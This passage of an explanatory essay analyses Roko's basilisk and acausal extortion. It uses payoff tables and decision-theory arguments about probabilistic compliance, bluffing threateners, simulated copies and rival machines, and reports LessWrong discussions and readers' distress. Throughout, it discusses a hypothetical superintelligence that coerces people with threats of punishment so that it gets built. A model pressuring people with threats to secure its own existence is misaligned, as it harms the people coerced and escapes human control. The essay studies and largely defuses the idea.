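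A day after publishing, the author lowered his confidence that the solution worked to 75 per cent, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough to be influenced before it had finished committing. Three days later he found what he thought might be a fatal flaw. An agent deciding on its commitments in private may still make an exception for opponents that have made themselves completely immovable, like a rock with an ultimatum written on it. If agents make this exception, their opponents benefit from making themselves immovable.

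Another participant answered that agents could learn to suspect rocks. If most of the rocks they met were former agents that had turned into rocks to get an unfair share, refusing all rocks would make sense, and no agent would gain by turning into one. This may well be right, but it depends on how common such rocks are, which an agent cannot know before meeting any.

### Giving in some of the time

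In Yudkowsky's response to an unfair demand, the target refuses only some of the time. *Probabilistic Negotiation* has the target accept a demand for $6 slightly less than five times in six, and accept larger demands less often.

| She demands | He accepts just under | She averages just under | He averages about |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 63% | $5 | $1.25 |
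| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

A player who refused every offer below $5 would also make unfair demands unprofitable, but would get nothing whenever someone made one. The reference page *ultimatum game* notes that flat refusal is especially costly between two players whose ideas of fairness differ only slightly. If one thinks $5 is fair and the other thinks $4.99 is, they could lose the whole $10 over a cent. But according to the page, nobody has derived the probabilistic rule from scratch in any plausible formal system. The rule starts from an idea of the fair share and does not explain where that idea comes from.

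The rule also works for the player making the offer. If he faces someone who accepts nothing below $9, *ultimatum game* suggests that he could offer $9 half the time and $1 otherwise. She then averages $4.50, less than she would get from an equal split.

Another forum writer has extended the rule to threats in general. Let *F* be what the other side would get from a fair outcome, *X* what it gets if you give in and *Y* what it gets if you don't. You should give in with a probability slightly below

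(*F* − *Y*) / (*X* − *Y*).

His example is a game of chicken. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, the one who swerves gets −1, and both get −100 if they crash. He takes the fair outcome to be tossing a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each driver 2 on average. If the other driver commits herself to going straight, you should swerve about 97 per cent of the time, so that she averages slightly less than she would from the coin toss. You still crash about 3 times in 100, compared with every time if you never swerved.

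On this view, it doesn't matter whether she committed before or after you chose your policy, because you respond to the demand the same way. If you know nothing about the other side's payoffs, the writer advises you not to give in at all.

The formula's results vary widely between threats. In the running example, the fair outcome for the threatener is 0. A threat breaks even when it works once in 21 times, so the target must comply no more often than that. Complying this rarely reduces the target's losses only slightly. Against a threatener certain to punish refusals, it loses about 95.7 on average, compared with 100 if it always refuses.

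The countess is in a much better position because the baron gains 10 if she pays but loses 100 if he has to reveal the affair. She can therefore pay almost ten times in eleven without making blackmail worthwhile. If he blackmails her anyway, she loses about 18 on average, compared with 100 if she always refuses. How often she can pay without making blackmail worthwhile depends largely on how much the baron would lose by carrying out his threat, which made no difference in Armstrong's model.

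For the same reason, complying some of the time helps little against a superintelligence that loses almost nothing by punishing. If the threatener lost 0.01 by punishing, the target could comply only about once in 2,000 times, which is almost the same as never complying.

A threat against many people is more complicated because each of them controls only her own response. Suppose Roko's machine has a single policy for 1,000 donors, 100 of whom would give in. It gains 2,000 from those who comply and loses 900 by punishing the rest, for a net gain of 1,100. If one of the 100 refused instead, the net gain would still be 1,079, so her refusal would not protect her unless the machine could treat her separately. A machine that could identify the 900 in advance would do better to exempt them, since it would then gain 2,000.

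### Threateners that are bluffing

The limit of one in 21 assumes that the threatener loses something when the target refuses. A bluffer loses nothing then and still gains 20 whenever the target complies, so a target that complies once in 21 times gives it an average gain of about 0.95 per threat. In the general formula, *F* and *Y* are both zero for a bluffer, so the highest safe rate of compliance is zero too. If the bluffer lost, say, 0.2 each time it made a threat, the target could safely comply up to one time in a hundred.

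If a target complied at a fixed rate and couldn't tell bluffs from real threats, threateners that meant to punish would therefore gain nothing at best, while bluffers would still gain. Any threatener free to choose between bluffing and meaning it would bluff. But if every threat were a bluff, the target would have no reason to comply even one time in 21, because refusing a bluffer does it no harm.

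The target's difficulty is with threateners that have already bound themselves and can no longer choose to bluff. Complying occasionally reduces its losses to them but also rewards bluffers. In the running example, a target that complies once in 21 times saves an average of about 4.3 per real threat and loses about 0.48 per bluff. If the target had no influence on how many threats it received, it would gain from this policy when more than about one threat in ten was real, but it would then gain even more by complying every time. It has a reason to limit its compliance only if its policy affects which threats it receives.

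## Whether a threat must be taken seriously, and whether once is enough

A target's readiness to give in can affect which threats it receives, so it may seem safest never to have considered a threat. Someone who has not heard of Roko's machine cannot be frightened into helping it. The argument's usual name comes from this idea. According to the RationalWiki entry *Roko's basilisk*, a reader compared the argument to the Basilisk in a David Langford story, an image that harms anyone who sees it.

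People who worry about acausal threats tend to believe that such a threat has force only over people who take it seriously, that it is enough for one person to do so, or to do so once, and that afterwards it is too late to stop. Each of these beliefs needs its own argument. Even if a threat has force only over people who take it seriously, one such person may not make it worth carrying out, and she may still be able to change her mind.

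The question distresses some people. When Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post, he wrote that it had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, posted in 2023, the LessWrong moderator Raemon reported that about once a month a new user arrived with such fears. Explanations rarely helped for long, because the person soon thought of a case the explanation had not covered. Raemon suspected that people often kept returning to the question because they were anxious, and suggested sleep, exercise, and talking to friends or a therapist. He was partly guessing, since he had never seen anyone go from very worried to not worried. But he knew about a hundred people who took acausal trade seriously and did not fear extortion.

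### Thinking about the machine

The belief that thinking about the threat makes it dangerous goes back to Yudkowsky's comment on Roko's post in July 2010. He told readers not to think in sufficient detail about superintelligences that might be considering blackmail, because only this could give the machines a motive to follow through. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try would know enough detail to do so, and he was not sure that he did himself.

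It matters how much detail the target imagines the machine in, because the machine has a reason to carry out its threat only if the target's compliance depends on the machine's policy. Being frightened does not create that dependence. Raemon thinks making a specific deal with a superintelligence would require "an actually huge brain", and that vaguely imagining some future AI does not count.

His post also quotes Andrew Critch, who gives a reason to doubt this. Critch argues that distant civilisations would have little need to simulate each other, since they could reach agreements much more easily by writing out arguments or short proofs about each other. One anxious reader found this more frightening than the original idea. If nobody needs a simulation, being unable to run one is no protection. But a proof about an agent still needs premises about that agent. DupocBot could prove things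 about its opponent because it had the opponent's code. Critch's civilisations would start from what almost any reflective agent could agree to, and he expects the results to look much like ordinary moral norms. Such reasoning is little help in predicting whether a particular machine would punish a particular person.

When a worried forum user asked for a conclusive argument against acausal extortion, one answer was that there is no objective fact about whether it works, because "it's a choice you make". Only people who act on such threats create an incentive to make them.

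This is right about refusal, since a threatener gains nothing from a person who never complies, but it is less accurate about compliance. Someone who complies gives others a reason to threaten her, but she gives them a reason to carry out the threat only if she would have refused a bluffer.

The worried user replied by asking whether people always have this choice. They may well be unable to stop feeling afraid, but they can still refuse to hand over their money. A commenter under *Worrying less about acausal extortion* adds that understanding a decision theory, even thoroughly, is different from implementing it. Someone can follow every step of Roko's argument without becoming the kind of agent it describes.

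Whether a threat makes its target comply depends on how likely she thinks the punishment is, and even a serious worry may not be enough. Roko later wished he had never learned about the ideas behind his post, and he put the probability of the harm he feared at about 1 in 500. In the running example, a target complies only if punishment is more than 10 percentage points more likely after refusal than after compliance. With Roko's estimate, and no risk of punishment if she complies, she would expect to lose 0.2 by refusing and 10 by complying. The harm would have to be above 5,000, instead of 100, before complying made sense.

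One forum user recommended avoiding all knowledge of threats, because nobody would bother to blackmail a person who was certain not to find out. Another objected that this would also shut out useful knowledge, and that an agent should look for a better decision theory if learning something can hurt it. Someone who has already read about the threat can no longer avoid knowing about it, but reliably refusing to give in works just as well, because the threatener gains nothing in either case.

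### One frightened person

Roko foresaw the objection that nobody would take the threat seriously enough to act on it. He answered that one person at the Singularity Institute had been so severely worried that they had terrible nightmares. This is evidence that the idea can frighten somebody, but much weaker evidence that the fear changed how much anyone gave, especially as someone at an organisation devoted to this cause may already have been giving a good deal.

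Neither Roko nor his critics put numbers on the example, but we can do so with the payoffs from the running example. Suppose a threatener faces 1,000 targets, only one of whom would comply. It gains 20 if she complies and loses 1 each time it punishes a refusal.

| | Punish nobody | Threaten all 1,000 | Threaten only her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She complies whatever the threatener would do | +20 | −979 | +20 |
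| She complies only if the threatener would follow through | 0 | −979 | +20 |

If she would comply in any case, the threatener gets its 20 without punishing anybody, so her fear gives it no further reason to punish. If she would comply only with a threatener that follows through, threatening her alone is worth 20. Threatening everyone would still be a mistake, because the threatener would have to punish the other 999 people to gain the same 20. A general threat would pay off only if at least 48 of the 1,000 were like her, or if each punishment cost the threatener less than about 0.02.

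One person can be enough to make a threat worthwhile if she can tell a real threat from a bluff and the threatener can single her out. But then nobody is punished, because she complies with the real threat and the threatener has no reason to threaten anyone else. Someone who has worried about the machine but done nothing to help it is not in her position.

*Is acausal extortion possible*, a question posted on LessWrong, applies the idea to copies of a single person. Its author accepts that humans cannot model a superintelligence well enough for Roko's scenario to work, and so imagines an alien with an obedient superintelligence. The alien watches simulations of other worlds and finds someone who has thought of this scenario. It decides to create a huge number of copies of her and torture them unless she does what it wants. The copies have the same experiences as her, so she cannot tell whether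 she is one of them.

The RationalWiki entry argues that threats against copies mean nothing to someone who does not regard a copy as herself. That objection does not apply to the alien's threat, because the person threatened may already be a copy. She could still resolve to refuse, but the author doubts that this would protect her. No human can resolve this with complete certainty, and the author asks how anyone can be confident that none of her "bazillions of copies" will give in. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so some version of her surely gives in.

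But more copies also mean more refusals. If one version in a million gives in, the alien gains 20 once for every 999,999 punishments, whether there are a million versions or a trillion. With the payoffs of the running example, punishing is worthwhile for the alien only if the proportion that gives in is above one in 21, so she needs only a little over a 95 per cent probability of refusing. If the alien lost almost nothing by punishing, she would need to be nearly certain to refuse, but even then punishing would be worthwhile only if the versions that gave in would have refused a bluff.

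A moderator who replied to the question similarly suggested that she weight what happens to each version of herself by its share of reality. The author answered that the alien could make enough simulations for their share to be significant. Perhaps it could, but each simulation would use more resources on someone who will probably refuse.

Roko's plan to escape the threat also relied on a rare branch. According to *Roko's basilisk*, he proposed buying a lottery ticket with a firm commitment to give any winnings to the cause. Some version of him would win, and he thought this would count as having done his part. One winning version ought to be enough to satisfy the threat if one version giving in were enough to justify it, but weighting the versions by their share of reality makes both effects negligible.

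### Refusing after thinking it through

The most detailed argument that it can be too late comes from the forum writer who thinks that a crude model of the machine is enough. The writer suggests that people who have already thought about the threat at length may have passed a point beyond which trying to ignore it makes their situation worse. They could have protected themselves by resolving in advance never to take part in such bargains. Someone who makes that resolution only after feeling the force of the argument is already open to the machine's influence, and remains so even if she decides to stop thinking about it. The writer adds that the forum's users agree that the threat fails but disagree about why, and concludes that even a one-in-a-thousand chance is too high, so a rational person in this position would give in.

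This reasoning wrongly assumes that something is settled when a person first takes the threat seriously. At that point she has neither given nor withheld anything, and the machine does not exist.

Under CDT, her earlier thoughts are part of the past. Her choice comes before the machine's, so it can still causally affect what the machine later learns about her. She should compare the chance of punishment if she complies with the chance if she refuses. A month of worrying changes neither, unless she has learned something about the machine. If the machine also follows CDT, it has no reason to punish past refusals, so refusing after a year of doubt is as good as refusing at once.

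Lateness does matter when a threatener has already acted. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz writes of his $1 blackmailer, "Of course you should pay!" That blackmailer has already demanded money, whereas Roko's donors have received no demand. A person can agree with Schwarz about the blackmailer and still refuse to help the machine, because his example gives her no reason to think the machine would punish her.

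A theory that judges whole policies evaluates her choice from the point before she started thinking about the threat. Her possible policies include refusing even after being frightened, and refusing at first but giving in after enough worry. A threatener able to predict her would care about how she acts in the end, so it would have something to gain only if her policy were to give in eventually.

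On this view, refusing now shows what her policy was all along. One participant in the forum discussion explained that a person cannot change what an accurate predictor has already predicted about her, but that her acts still determine the prediction. If the machine predicted that she would give in and she refuses, its prediction was wrong.

Whether such a theory recommends refusing depends, as with refusal policies in general, on how many threateners would punish a known refuser anyway. How long she has spent thinking does not affect that number. If refusing was the best policy on the first day, it is still the best policy a year later, because the theory evaluates it from the same earlier standpoint on both days.

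The exception is a person who has reasoned her way to an accurate model of a particular machine and can see from it that the machine will punish her for refusing. She would be in Alice's position, and under CDT she should comply. Her knowledge of the machine would put her in that position, and the writer's argument doesn't provide such knowledge, because it describes how a machine might reason without showing that any machine will.

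Raemon has a quicker argument for dropping the subject. If acausal threats are risky, thinking about them is dangerous, and if they are not, worrying about them is mostly a waste of time. This omits one of his own hypotheses, that the threats are likely and people can take practical steps to prevent them, so it will not reassure someone who believes that hypothesis. Seeing that more thinking will not make her refusal any less effective would give her a better reason to stop.

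### Answers that confirm themselves

The forum writer has a further reason for thinking that the machine would punish people. Both the machine and its potential creators can ask whether it would benefit from punishing those who did not help. Either answer may confirm itself, because people who foresee a "yes" will help, which makes punishing worthwhile, while people who foresee a "no" will not help, which makes it pointless. The writer favours "yes" because many people are still deeply disturbed by the idea, despite the counterarguments and their own wish not to believe it. The writer also thinks the reasoning is so simple and general that nobody can escape it merely by declaring themselves an exception.

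Both answers can be consistent, as the program games showed, but "yes" requires much more. In the group of 1,000, "yes" is consistent only if at least 48 people comply who would have refused a bluffer. "No" is consistent if everybody refuses, or if nobody has ever heard of the question. Counting disturbed people helps decide between the answers only with evidence of what those people do and whether they would act differently if the machine were harmless.

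People could also go on believing that the machine would carry out the threat when it would not. Nothing they observed before the machine existed would correct them, so the belief could last indefinitely. However long it lasted, it would not give the machine a reason to carry out the threat.

The writer compares people who have heard the argument to players in a prisoner's dilemma. They would do best if they all refused, but each is too afraid of what will happen to her if the others give in. This comparison makes their position look worse than it is. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the better choice whatever the others do, but here the better choice depends on how many others comply. If fewer than 48 of the 1,000 would comply, the machine has no reason to make a general threat, so someone who refuses loses nothing and someone who complies loses 10. Complying is the better choice only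 if enough others are already doing it for the right reasons and the machine does not exempt those who refuse.

Another forum user noticed a problem with the idea that people might build the machine out of fear of each other. They would have a reason to race only if they all expected the first superintelligence to punish those who did not contribute. They could build many other kinds, and it would be hard to get everyone to settle on one that nobody wants.

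### Rival threateners

Roko considered a single machine, but a forum user imagines two possible rivals with opposite demands. Machine A would punish people who did not help to create it, and machine B would punish those who helped create A. The possibility of being punished by B for complying with A weakens A's threat. Suppose a target in the running example thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that A will punish it for refusing and a 6 per cent chance that B will punish it for complying. It expects to lose 15 by refusing and 16 by complying, so it should refuse, even though A's punishment is more than twice as likely as B's.

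Others in the discussion compared the threat to *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story in which a mugger claims magical powers and promises Pascal an enormous reward for handing over his money. One of them complained that Pascal considers only that the mugger is lying or that he will bless Pascal with 1,000 quadrillion extra years of happy life, when the mugger might equally be a malevolent magician who will take the money and curse Pascal for just as long.

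The usual reply is that some threateners are more likely than others. The LessWrong wiki's page on acausal trade, as quoted in *Is acausal extortion possible*, describes agents that weight their efforts by the probability that each trading partner exists. The user who had asked for a conclusive argument thought that a machine that wanted to exist was more likely than one that wanted the opposite, and that the fame of Roko's version made it the obvious one for people and machines to converge on. This user pointed out that a person who cannot predict a chess program's exact moves can still guess that it would give up a pawn before a queen.

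The possibilities are probably not exactly balanced. But people can make the guess about chess because they know the rules and what counts as winning, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of how superintelligences will treat past threats. The user's opponent added that the fame of an argument has very little influence on which machine gets built.

It also doesn't help much that most machines would want to exist, because making one more likely makes others less likely. The worried user suggested that future machines might act as a group and punish people on behalf of all its members. The opponent saw no reason to expect this, since the machines' goals might differ from each other's as much as from human goals, and many of the machines might care about people. If such a group did form, it might just as well agree to forbid extortion.

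*Is acausal extortion possible* finds no comfort in rival extortionists, because they seem to guarantee punishment whatever you do. In its example, one alien wants you to order chocolate ice cream, because through a long chain of events this will make some future AI slightly more to the alien's liking. Another alien wants you to order vanilla. The paper concludes that you may as well order what you like, but you will be tortured either way.

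Another participant objected that the aliens cannot coerce you into doing what they want if you do not know what they want. If their threats cancel out, they also have no reason to punish you, because each would lose 1 by doing so and gain nothing, since neither changes what you order. An alien that had settled its policy without allowing for rivals might still punish you, as in a commitment race, so some danger remains. The author grants that there might also be agents that hurt people for the sake of it. But those agents would do so whether or not anyone had thought about extortion, and the author mainly feared that thinking about it had made things worse.

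Some people reply that the harm would be so terrible that even a tiny chance of it should decide the matter. The worried user thought that complying with the machine was probably safer, even if the probabilities were below 1 per cent or even 0.1 per cent. The condition for complying partly supports this. If the harm is 1,000,000 instead of 100, the target should comply if refusing raises the probability of punishment by more than 1 in 100,000. But if complying raises that probability by 1 in 100,000, the target expects to lose 10 through punishment, on top of the 10 it loses by complying.

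As the harm grows, the burden of complying matters less, and the decision depends more on whether complying makes punishment more or less likely. If the harm counts as infinitely bad and punishment is possible whether or not one complies, both options have the same infinite expected loss, and the calculation cannot recommend either. Assuming that punishment is equally likely either way would also be a guess, as a commenter under *Is acausal extortion possible* observes, so the possibility of rivals does not prove that the threat has no force. But anyone who relies on the size of the harm has to know which of two very small probabilities is larger, and both concern machines that nobody has designed.
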